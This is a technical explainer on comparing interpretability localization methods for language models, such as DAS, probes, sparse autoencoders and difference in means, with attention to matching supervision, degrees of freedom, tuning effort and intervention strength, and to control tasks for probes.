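# Controlling for supervision and expressivity when comparing interpretability localization methods

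## How methods locate a causal variable, and why their scores are hard to compare

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every word that might come next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour in terms of its activations. Much of this work is localization, which means finding the part of the activations that carries a particular piece of information the model uses, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A localization method is a procedure for finding that part.

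Researchers compare several such methods by score, but the scores are hard to compare because the methods differ in how they are trained. Some use labels and others don't. Some adjust thousands of parameters to raise the score, while others need only one subtraction. When a heavily trained method beats a simple one, the better score may come from the method's training rather than from anything the model had learned.

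### The author near the senators

*CausalGym* (2024), by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, is a collection of 29 grammatical tasks for testing localization methods. One pair of sentence openings, shown with the verb that should follow each, is "The author near the senators is" and "The authors near the senators are". The openings differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. "Senators" is a distractor because it is plural in both openings and closer to the verb, but does not determine the verb's form. A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would put "are" after both openings, so a model that gets both right must be using, in some form, whether the subject is singular or plural.

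Researchers like the task because the rule is easy to state, yet simple statistics over neighbouring words can't solve it. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, break it into three jobs: recognising and storing the subject's number, carrying that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favouring the matching verb form there. The task also works on larger models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports agreement experiments on six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion.

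The hypothesis is that the model chooses the verb in two steps. It sets a variable N to "singular" or "plural" according to the subject, then outputs "is" if N is singular and "are" if N is plural. N is a causal variable, an intermediate quantity that affects the output, so changing N while keeping the sentence the same changes the verb. A localization method tries to determine whether something inside the model plays the role of N and, if so, where it is.

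A causal variable could be in many places in a model. A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result back in. The running total is called the residual stream. Arora and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck, because information from the input can only reach the output if some token's residual stream holds it at every layer. Arora and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, study Pythia-1b, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per token at each layer. If each word of "The author near the senators" is one token, this five-word opening has 80 vectors, containing 163,840 numbers in total.

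A vector of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and the coordinate of a point along the arrow is their dot product (multiply matching entries, then add). Each neuron corresponds to one axis, but a model's variables need not line up with the axes. A single direction spans a one-dimensional subspace, and several directions can span a larger one. For a two-valued variable such as N, one direction may well be enough. Yao and colleagues traced the main number signal in pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), and found that the signal passes through a one-dimensional channel in that head.

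### Swapping one direction

A direction can correlate with number without the model using it. The standard test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the activation from one run with the corresponding part from another. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) treats the more popular term "activation patching" as a synonym, though other researchers use it more loosely.

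The test needs two inputs. The base input b is the one whose run the researcher alters, here "The author near the senators". The source input s supplies the replacement, here "The authors near the senators". Given a layer, a token and a direction a, the steps are:

1. Run the model on s and save the activation at the chosen layer and token. Call it f(s).
2. Run the model on b as far as the same place, which gives f(b).
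3. Replace f(b) with f(b) + ((f(s) − f(b)) · a) a.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and record the probabilities of "is" and "are".

The formula moves the base activation along a until its coordinate in that direction equals the source's, without changing its coordinates in perpendicular directions. For example, in two dimensions, let f(b) = (2, 1), f(s) = (3, 4) and a = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The base's coordinate along a is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the source's is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. The difference is 3, so the intervention adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4) to the base, giving a new activation of (3.8, 3.4). Its coordinate along a is now 5, and its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1, as it was in the base.

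The arrow must have length one, because with an arrow twice as long, the same formula would push the activation four times as far. The new activation, (3.8, 3.4), is a mixture of the base and source activations, and possibly one that no real sentence would produce.

If a carries N, the model should now continue the singular opening with "are". This is the counterfactual label, the output the hypothesised algorithm gives when N takes its value from the source and everything else stays as in the base.

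*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network that computes "p and q" to show why methods look for directions that don't line up with single neurons. The network's two hidden neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the neurons sum to more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first input with the source's gives the algorithm two true inputs, so it outputs "true". Replacing the first neuron's value in the same way gives the network about 0.60 plus the base's 0.94, or 1.54, so it outputs "false". Someone who tested only neurons would conclude that the network doesn't implement the algorithm. If the hidden vector is rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, every intervention gives the correct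 output.

For a larger subspace, the formula adds one term for each of the perpendicular directions that span it. The limiting case is swapping the whole vector. Doing this at the last token after the final layer makes the model's output identical to its output for the source sentence. The score is then perfect, but it doesn't show which part of the vector carries grammatical number.

### Two ways to score a swap

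Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of interventions after which the model's output equals the counterfactual label. Suppose a researcher runs ten interventions. In five, the base and source sentences differ in grammatical number, and the model switches its verb to match the source in three. In the other five, both sentences have the same number, so the counterfactual label is the base's own verb, and the model outputs it every time. IIA is (3 + 5)/10 = 0.8.

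On the five informative pairs alone, IIA would be 3/5 = 0.6. An intervention that did nothing would score 0.5 on the full set (assuming the model is right on the unaltered sentences) and 0 on the informative pairs. So an IIA score means little unless you know how the researchers chose the pairs. Researchers may also discard examples. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for localization methods, keeps only examples where the unaltered model answers correctly on the base input and every counterfactual input.

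The log odds-ratio measures how far the intervention shifts the model from the base label towards the source label. Writing p for the original model and p* for the model under intervention, it is

log [ (p(is) / p(are)) × (p*(are) / p*(is)) ],

with all four probabilities taken on the base sentence. Suppose the model starts with 0.6 for "is" and 0.1 for "are", and the intervention changes these to 0.2 and 0.4. The ratio is 6 × 2 = 12, and its natural logarithm is about 2.48. Zero means the intervention had no effect on the odds.

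The two measures can disagree. If the intervention had left "is" at 0.3 and "are" at 0.2, the log odds-ratio would still be log 4, or about 1.39, but the intervention would count as a failure under IIA because "is" would remain the more likely verb. The log odds-ratio also has no upper limit. If the intervention had instead raised "are" to 0.9 and lowered "is" to 0.01, the log odds-ratio would rise to 6.29, but the intervention would still count as a single success under IIA.

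A score of 6.29 is not obviously better than one of 2.48. Suppose the model assigns 0.6 to "are" and 0.1 to "is" when given the plural sentence, and the reverse when given the singular. Changing the noun itself would then score log 36, or about 3.58. A swap that scores 6.29 has a stronger effect than the grammatical change it is meant to imitate, which is a reason for suspicion.

### Where the direction comes from

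So far the direction a has been a given. The methods differ in how they arrive at it.

To build a probe, researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each one singular or plural, and train a classifier to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe computes a · f(x) plus a constant and converts the result into probabilities, so researchers can use its weight vector, scaled to length one, in the swap formula.

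Difference in means needs the same labels but no training loop. It takes the average activation for plural subjects, subtracts the average for singular ones, and uses the result as the direction.

Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and finds the direction along which the activations vary most. That direction encodes number only if number is the largest source of variation in the sample, and it may well not be if the sentences contain many different nouns and prepositions.

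A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the model's activations, again without labels. An encoder converts an activation into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The training loss adds the rebuilding error to a penalty on the size of the features:

‖decode(encode(f(x))) − f(x)‖ + λ ‖encode(f(x))‖₁,

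where λ sets how much sparsity counts. The rebuilding is never exact in practice. Nor does the SAE indicate which of its thousands of features is the one for number, so somebody has to choose. According to *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), practitioners usually rank features by how closely they vary with the behaviour, using correlations or differences between class averages, and then intervene on the winners. The paper's complaint is that a ranking by association and a ranking by effect can come apart.

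Probes have the same weakness. Suppose a plural subject adds one to both coordinates of a two-dimensional activation, and the later layers use only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate will classify every sentence correctly, even though swapping that coordinate won't change the model's output. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) places probing between mainly correlational methods that need little compute and causal methods that need a lot. It warns that high probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, and that a probe may learn the task instead of uncovering what the model represents.

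Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the paper with the 20-degree example, gets around this by training on interventions directly. In the one-direction version that Arora and colleagues use, it begins with a random direction at a chosen layer and token. It performs the swap on a training pair, checks how much probability the model now gives to the source's verb, and works out by gradient descent how to turn the direction so that this probability rises. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Over a training set T of base and source pairs, with y_s as the source's label, the loss is

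L(a) = − Σ log p*(y_s | b, s), summed over the pairs in T,

where p* is the model with the swap along a in place. If the swap gives "are" a probability of 0.4, the pair contributes 0.92 to the loss. At 0.9 it contributes 0.11. Arora and colleagues run 100 such updates on 400 examples. In pythia-1b the optimiser has 2,048 numbers to adjust.

The general version learns a rotation of the whole activation space and assigns a block of the rotated coordinates to each causal variable. Its loss compares the network's output after a swap with the output of the hypothesised algorithm after the matching swap. The researcher still picks the layer, the token and the size of each block by hand. The definition would also allow any other invertible and differentiable function in place of the rotation.

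DAS remains in regular use. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) applies it to models that judge which of two quantities is larger. Swaps within the subspaces for numerical difference and unit difference steered the models' decisions more strongly than swaps within the baseline subspaces.

### What a high score can mean

Of these five methods, only DAS fits its direction using the model's output after an intervention. The score measures that same output, so DAS has an advantage over the other four. A probe optimises classification, PCA optimises variance, an SAE optimises reconstruction, and difference in means optimises no particular objective.

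On a favourable reading, a high DAS score means that the model does store the subject's number along some direction. DAS would then find that direction, while the other methods only approximate it, because DAS is fitted using the later layers' behaviour. This is why one would use DAS, and in the toy case above it would correctly settle on the second coordinate.

The other possible explanation is that DAS has created an effect the model never had. The activations for "author" and "authors" differ in many ways, some unrelated to grammar. They may happen to differ along some direction in the 2,048-dimensional space that makes the later layers produce "are" when an intervention moves the activation far enough along it. The model need not use that direction when it reads an ordinary sentence. Gradient descent could find either this direction or one the model does use, because both lower the loss.

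Some evidence suggests that this worry is more than theoretical. On the smallest Pythia model, DAS averaged a log odds-ratio of 3.94 across all of Arora and colleagues' tasks, while swapping the entire activation averaged 1.40. DAS moved the output much further even though it swapped only one direction and so used less of the source.

A low score is just as ambiguous. PCA may do badly because the model has no number direction at that layer, or because PCA finds directions without using any information about number.

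In practice, the methods are also less distinct than their training objectives suggest. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best overall at locating causal variables and that SAE features did no better than plain neurons. But they selected the neurons, principal components and SAE features by training a mask, a yes-or-no switch for each feature, to maximise the score under interventions, rather than by correlation. Every method except the full-vector swap therefore got some training on the model's output. DAS could rotate its directions freely, while the other trained methods could only switch existing features on or off.

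The ranking also depended on whether scores were averaged across layers or taken from each method's best layer. For the variable that holds the answer to a multiple-choice science question in Gemma-2 2B, DAS had an average IIA of 88% across layers, compared with 82% for masked neurons. At each method's best layer, masked neurons scored higher, with 99% compared with 94% for DAS.

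## Matching labels, parameters and search effort

A high score might come from the method's training, so one check is to give every method the same resources and see whether the ranking holds. This requires first listing the resources each method uses, because different methods use different kinds.

### What each method uses

The table covers the search for one binary variable, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, in a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions per token. A class label gives the variable's value in a sentence, such as "plural". The masks are the trained on-off switches that Mueller and colleagues applied to neurons and SAE features.

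| Method | Labels | Model's output used in training | Unlabelled text | Numbers fitted to the task | Left to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-vector swap | none | no | none | none | layer, token |
| Difference in means | class | no | none | 2,048, by averaging | layer, token |
| Linear probe | class | no | none | 2,049 | layer, token, penalty on weights |
| PCA | only to choose a component | no | the task's own sentences | 2,048 per component | layer, token, component |
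| One SAE feature | class, to choose the feature | no | a large corpus | one choice among 16,384 | layer, token, dictionary, ranking rule |
| Mask over neurons | counterfactual | yes | none | 2,048 switches | layer, token, learning rate |
| Mask over SAE features | counterfactual | yes | a large corpus | 16,384 switches | layer, token, dictionary, learning rate |
| DAS, one direction | counterfactual | yes | none | 2,048 | layer, token, learning rate, number of updates |

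Even the labels column is ambiguous, because "equal data" could mean equal numbers of sentences or of pairs. In the agreement task, counterfactual pairs need no extra labelling, since the right verb after a swap is the one that fits the source sentence. So 144 labelled sentences give 144 × 143 = 20,592 ordered pairs of base and source. In MIB, 110 training questions in one multiple-choice task become roughly 300 training examples, because each question comes with several altered versions.

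Access to the model's output is also a resource. A probe gets one class label per sentence, while DAS gets a probability and a 2,048-entry gradient from every trial swap.

### Counting degrees of freedom

It takes 2,048 numbers to write down a direction in a 2,048-dimensional space, but the direction must have length one, so only 2,047 of them can vary freely. For a subspace spanned by k directions in d dimensions, k vectors take kd numbers. Many sets of vectors span the same subspace, though. Replacing each vector with a mixture of the k originals leaves the subspace unchanged, and such a replacement involves k × k numbers. The count is therefore

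kd − k² = k(d − k).

With d = 2,048, one direction has 2,047 degrees of freedom and eight have 8 × 2,040 = 16,320.

The general version of DAS learns a rotation of the whole 2,048-dimensional space. The first axis has 2,047 free parameters, the second has 2,046 because it must be perpendicular to the first, and so on, for a total of 2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128. These should not all count as DAS parameters if it swaps only one fixed block. Swapping a block of eight coordinates replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace and leaves the rest alone, so turning the axes within the subspace, or within the space perpendicular to it, doesn't change the result. This means 2,079,808 of the rotation's parameters have no effect on the swap, and Mueller and colleagues train only the k vectors that span the block.

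The size of the block matters much more, since k(d − k) is largest when k is half of d. Mueller and colleagues gave DAS 16 dimensions for the variable that holds the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. For the variable that holds the answer's letter, they gave it half the residual stream, reasoning that token embeddings occupy a higher-dimensional space. Gemma-2 2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so the two subspaces have 36,608 and 1,327,104 degrees of freedom. The second figure is the maximum for any subspace of that stream, and the smallest task had about 300 examples for fitting it.

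Choosing one SAE feature from a dictionary of 16,384 gives far less freedom to fit the labels than training a linear probe. The choice carries at most 14 bits, however many labels are used, because 2¹⁴ = 16,384. If the labels are coin flips and each feature is either active or inactive on each sentence, a given feature matches 20 labels with a probability of 1 in 1,048,576, so the chance that at least one of the 16,384 features matches them is under 2%. A linear probe with 2,048 weights and a constant can match any labelling of 2,049 sentences, as long as their activations are affinely independent.

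The 14-bit limit applies only to selecting a single feature. A mask over the whole dictionary has 16,384 switches, eight times the number of free parameters in one-direction DAS, so selecting features with a mask means fitting a large supervised model.

### Equal counts, unequal freedom

Difference in means, a linear probe and one-direction DAS all produce a direction with 2,047 free parameters, but only DAS can use them to fit quirks of the layers above the chosen one. Replacing those layers would change the DAS direction but not the other two. CausalGym (Arora et al.) found that methods with the same number of parameters differ in selectivity, which is how much better a method does on the real task than on one with arbitrary labels.

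*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compares one-direction methods on equal data. It studies steering, which is related to localization. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it writes, so that its text includes a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The comparison covers 500 concepts at each of four places across two Gemma-2 models. For each concept, every supervised method had access to the same 144 examples, half with the concept and half without.

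The two tests were detection and steering. The detection test measures how well the direction separates new texts that contain the concept from those that don't. Its score is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance). In the steering test, another language model gives each output three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is their harmonic mean, so one bad grade lowers it sharply.

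| Method | What its training optimises | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | nothing | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | classification | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | the model's output, with a direction that also detects | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Supervised steering vector | the model's output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its description | reconstruction | 0.695 | 0.165 |
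| SAE feature, chosen with the 144 examples | reconstruction | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The first three methods are nearly tied on detection, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a direction to make the example responses more likely, then adds it in proportion to how strongly the text already matches it. Training on the output isn't enough by itself, because the supervised steering vector is also trained this way and came last. The order doesn't follow either parameter count or label count.

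### Giving the labels to the SAE

The last two rows of the table show the effect of giving an SAE some of the supervision. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written descriptions of SAE features, so each concept had a feature that supposedly matched it. Using that feature, the SAE scored only 0.695 on detection. When they used the 144 examples to pick the feature with the highest AUROC, the score rose to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to difference in means. Most of the SAE's apparent weakness at detection therefore came from a lack of labels, or of good descriptions.

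The detection test is also rather easy. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. A method can therefore score well on this test without revealing much about what the model represents.

Labels didn't improve the SAE's steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. This doesn't show that the dictionary lacks good steering features, because Wu and colleagues chose features by their association with the concept and not by their effect. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a different supervised pipeline and brought SAEs close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a finetuning method that averaged 0.615 for Wu and colleagues. Using labels better therefore seems to remove most of the SAEs' large steering deficit. These two results don't establish whether SAEs would still trail ReFT-r1 if both had the same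 labels and selection effort.

### Several budgets instead of one

A comparison at 144 examples shows how the methods rank only at that size. A method with few free choices may score best with ten labels but not with a thousand, so it is fairer to train every method at several training-set sizes and plot the scores. Wu and colleagues did this for ReFT-r1 on ten concepts, using eight sizes from 6 to 144 examples and three random seeds. Scores at the earlier layers rose with more data, and performance levelled off past a certain size. They plotted no curve for the other methods, so the experiment shows that ReFT-r1 needs fewer than 144 examples, but not at what size the ranking of the methods would change.

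Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, varied the number of labels given to both SAE probes and ordinary classifiers. They reasoned that if an SAE has already sorted activations into meaningful features, a classifier built on those features should need fewer labels, so its advantage should be largest when labels are scarce or unreliable. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes take the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differs most between the two classes and fit a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary classifiers trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

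They changed one condition at a time:

- the number of training examples, with 20 values from 2 to 1,024;
- the share of positive examples, with 19 values from 5% to 95%;
- the share of flipped labels, with 11 values from none to half.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any of these settings, even when data was scarce, where they were expected to overtake the other probes. The study measures classification, not the effect of interventions, so it can't show whether SAE features would help a causal method that has only a few counterfactual pairs.

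### Tuning trials and other searches

Every additional setting a researcher tries is another chance to get a high score by luck. Suppose ten settings are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. On average, the best of the ten scores will be 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, and the best of a hundred will be 2.51 above it. A method with more settings to tune therefore has an advantage even if tuning doesn't improve it.

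Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in common SAE metrics by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For classification from a single feature on five datasets, the standard deviation was 0.009, and two single runs had to differ by 0.035 before the difference was reliable. With that standard deviation, keeping the best of ten tries would add about 0.014 by luck alone. A version of the metric that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets had a standard deviation of 0.001 and needed a difference of 0.004. Using more datasets makes the comparison less sensitive to lucky picks, although Chanin found that even this version separated variants of one SAE architecture poorly.

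Kantamneni and colleagues limited each classifier to ten hyperparameter settings and chose between them using validation data, not the test set. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five ordinary classifiers raised the test score when the classifier with the best validation score was used for each dataset. With ample, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

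Their search was not perfectly even. They used the model layer where the ordinary classifiers did best, which favours those classifiers, and they chose the SAEs partly by test scores, which favours the SAEs. For the label noise experiments, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression instead of choosing a method on validation data, because flipped labels make that data unreliable.

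The same study shows how improving only one side can distort a comparison. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary classifiers on 2.2% of datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues then let the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation across all tokens and tested them on 60 datasets, still against ordinary classifiers that read only the last token. The win rate rose about ninefold, to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary classifiers a learned way of combining tokens and used validation data to choose between the versions on both sides.

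A hidden test set limits another kind of search, the repeated submission of a method until it scores well. MIB provides training, validation and public test sets, but researchers can only get a score on its private test set by submitting their method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the private set for the smallest multiple-choice task has 50 questions. Each question is worth two percentage points, so small differences between methods on this task mean little even without any search.

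### Is an SAE's pretraining a cost?

An SAE with 16,384 features for a 2,048-dimensional stream has about 67 million weights and must be trained on a large amount of text, whereas difference in means only requires computing two averages. Whether a matched comparison should account for the SAE's training depends on the comparison's purpose.

SAE training is arguably shared infrastructure because it happens once, uses no labels, and produces a dictionary that can be used for any number of variables. Nobody counts the language model's pretraining as part of a probe's training, and public SAE collections such as Gemma Scope are likewise free to download.

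However, SAEs are available only for some models. Wu and colleagues had to use SAEs from the base version of Gemma-2-2B for the instruction-tuned version, which had none of its own. The supervised alternative is also cheap. They estimate that generating 144 examples for one concept costs about $0.008, so the examples for a supervised dictionary of 16,000 concepts would cost about $128. But a supervised dictionary can contain only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand, while an SAE may reveal others.

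Someone choosing a tool for Gemma can ignore the compute used to pretrain its sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because that pretraining is already done. Compute is also the wrong measure for judging whether a high score reflects the model or the method. Unlabelled pretraining can't leak counterfactual labels into the features, so it shouldn't count as supervision. Comparisons should account for the number of available features, because a larger dictionary gives label-based selection more candidates. Comparisons with SAEs that have random components can test whether the pretraining contributed anything.

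### Equal strength

Two interventions may differ in effect only because one changes the activations more. In an interchange intervention, the change has a natural size, since it must make the base's coordinate equal to the source's. Rescaling the change turns the swap into a kind of steering. However, the natural size depends on how a method measures the coordinate, and for SAE features this is partly arbitrary.

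Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, studied this on the choice between "is" and "are" after a distracting noun, and between "himself" and "herself". They kept the model, dictionary, sentence pair and group of 6 or 12 features fixed, and changed only the code, which is their term for the activation strengths assigned to the features. One code came from the SAE's encoder. Another came from refitting the strengths, using only features the encoder had switched on, to reconstruct the activation at least as well. For each code, they took the difference between the source and base strengths, decoded it into activations, and added the result to the base run.

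They measured each effect as a log odds-ratio. The encoder's intervention served as the reference, and the gap is how far another code's effect lies from it. Before measuring the gap, they rescaled the other code's push in one of several ways. Norm matching gives it the same length as the reference push. KL matching scales it until it has disturbed the model's whole next-word distribution as much as the reference did, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

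KL = Σ p(w) log [ p(w) / p*(w) ],

summed over all words w, with p before the intervention and p* after it.

Two interventions can change a model's output distribution by the same KL divergence and still have different effects on the behavior being measured. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 0.6, "are" 0.1 and all other words together 0.3. An intervention that changes these to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 has a KL of 0.43 and a log odds-ratio of 2.48. Another intervention could lower "is" to 0.218 and "are" to 0.036 and shift the lost probability to unrelated words. Its KL would also be 0.43, but its log odds-ratio would be about zero because the odds of "is" over "are" would still be about six to one.

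Most of the apparent difference between codes was a difference in intervention strength, which the length of the push measured poorly. On 304 new inputs for a Llama model, the refitted code had an average gap of 0.181 after norm matching and 0.021 after KL matching. The reference made the model prefer the source's verb on 175 of these inputs. With norm matching, the refitted code failed to do this on 11 of the 175 and did it on one other input. With KL matching, it reproduced every decision. In a harsher test, Zhang and colleagues built codes that pushed in a different direction from the reference but with the same length at every token. The average gap was 0.752 at equal length and 0.028 after KL matching, and the number of inputs on which the two interventions disagreed about the verb fell from 77 to 8.

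There are two reasons not to adopt KL matching as a general remedy. On 24 inputs from the gender task, matching the length separately at each token gave a smaller gap (0.012) than KL matching did (0.047). Also, some pushes do not reach the target at any permitted scale, so the hardest cases can drop out of the average. Matching failed for 26 of 504 inputs in the harsher test and for 24 of 40 in its gender version.

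KL matching and norm matching over the whole push both fit one number per input, but KL matching finds its number by running the model on the input being evaluated and comparing the result with the reference's output. This gives it an advantage that a parameter count doesn't measure, so Zhang and colleagues treat KL matching as a diagnostic. When they chose one shared scale from other inputs, the average gap in Gemma-2-9B fell only from 0.876 to 0.704, and the gap grew on 216 of 346 inputs.

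AxBench instead lets each method use its own best steering strength. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and scored it on five others. They also plotted the score for presence of the concept against the score for relevance to the instruction across all strengths. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given level of relevance, so its lead over the other steering directions isn't due to one badly chosen strength.

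### The comparison in MIB

For localization proper, MIB comes closest to a matched comparison. All its trained methods use the same pairs of inputs and the same layers and hand-picked tokens. They also share a loss, the cross-entropy between the model's output after a swap and the counterfactual label. A mask m, with one entry per feature, sets the features of the base run to

m × (source features) + (1 − m) × (base features).

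During training, the entries lie between 0 and 1, and a gradually falling temperature pushes each one towards 0 or 1. For SAE features, Mueller and colleagues add back the part of the base activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct, so that poor reconstruction doesn't spoil the swap.

The position of the correct answer is the more informative of the two multiple-choice variables. For the answer's letter, a full-vector swap reaches 100% IIA at its best layer without any training, so best-layer scores can't rank the methods. These are the IIA scores for the position variable on the easier science questions, averaged across layers, with the best layer in brackets:

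| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76% (88%) | 74% (84%) |
| Mask over neurons | 63% (80%) | 69% (82%) |
| Mask over principal components | 64% (81%) | 72% (83%) |
| Mask over SAE features | 54% (70%) | 55% (67%) |
| Full-vector swap | 43% (74%) | 47% (72%) |

Masks over SAE features did worse than masks over neurons in both models, even though they were trained with the same labels and loss and had more entries. At the best layer, they even did worse than swapping everything. However, Mueller and colleagues didn't search hyperparameters exhaustively for any method and used one learning rate for nearly all of them. The methods may therefore not have been tuned equally well, since a mask with many thousands of entries may need different settings than one with 2,304.

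The deficit is also specific to these SAEs, not common to all unsupervised features. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applied the same kind of mask to features from a method that models the local geometry of activations without labels. This method consistently beat the unsupervised baselines and was often competitive with the supervised ones. That comparison isn't perfectly matched either, since the new method's scores come from MIB's validation data and the baselines' scores come from the original paper.

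DAS still leads after matching, but the size of its lead varies. It beats masked neurons by 13 points in Gemma and 5 in Llama, but at the best layer in Llama it beats masked principal components by only one point. Mueller and colleagues take the advantage over neurons as evidence that variables lie along directions that don't line up with single neurons. However, DAS had 36,608 degrees of freedom for this variable in Gemma, while the neuron mask had 2,304 switches. Restricting DAS to one direction would reduce its count to 2,303, nearly equal to the mask's, but DAS could still adjust that direction continuously, while each switch is only on or off. Measuring how much of the lead comes from fitting alone requires running both methods on a task where the model has nothing for them to find.

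## Control tasks for probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces control tasks, in which a probe learns to predict a random label assigned to each distinct word. Because the labels are random, the model contains no information about them, so the probe's accuracy measures how much it can fit by itself.

### A random label for every word

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word in a sentence a grammatical category. The tag set has 45 categories, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns. The control task uses the same 45 tags but draws one at random for each word type, meaning each distinct word however often it occurs. Every occurrence of that word then gets the same tag. One possible draw for a five-word example is:

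| | the | author | near | the | senators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | singular noun | preposition | determiner | plural noun |
| Control tag | verb | adverb | singular noun | verb | preposition |

The model can't have learned these control tags, since nothing in English connects "author" with "adverb". To predict them, a probe must recognise each word from its activation and memorise the word's tag.

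Suppose the training text contains "the", "author" and "near" but not "senators". On the real task, the probe tags all five words correctly because it can recognise an unseen plural noun. On the control task, it labels the four familiar words correctly but mislabels "senators". Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task, here 5/5 − 4/5 = 0.2. A smaller probe that could memorise only "the" would score 2/5 on the control task. If it still tagged all five words correctly on the real task, its selectivity would be 0.6, and its success would be better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech.

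Even a probe that has memorised the control tag of every training word has to guess on new words. If 20% of the test words are new and the probe always guesses the most common control tag, which is correct for 15% of them, its expected accuracy is 1 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.83.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe must pick the word that a given word grammatically depends on. In "the author", "the" depends on "author". The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always pick the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last word.

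### Similar accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang ran these tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. For dependency edges, which involve pairs of words, a bilinear probe takes the place of the linear one. It scores a pair by multiplying the two words' vectors through a single matrix. The figures are percentages, and the selectivities are in percentage points:

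| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
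| Dependency edges | MLP, one layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the one-layer MLP is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but 21.6 points more accurate on the control, so the hidden layer mostly adds capacity to memorise. On dependency edges, the MLPs are 3 to 5 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, but they learn the random rules about as well as the grammar. Hewitt and Liang don't rule out MLPs for this task, because a bilinear probe may miss some information about syntax.

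The usual way to restrain a probe is dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, but it did little to restrain the MLPs. One likely reason is that dropout is meant to stop a probe from learning patterns that hold only in the training data, but a memorised word label is still correct when the word appears in a test sentence.

Shrinking the probe worked better. Cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on parts of speech, but it substantially lowered accuracy on the real dependency-edge task. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped at some strengths, which Hewitt and Liang had to find by trial.

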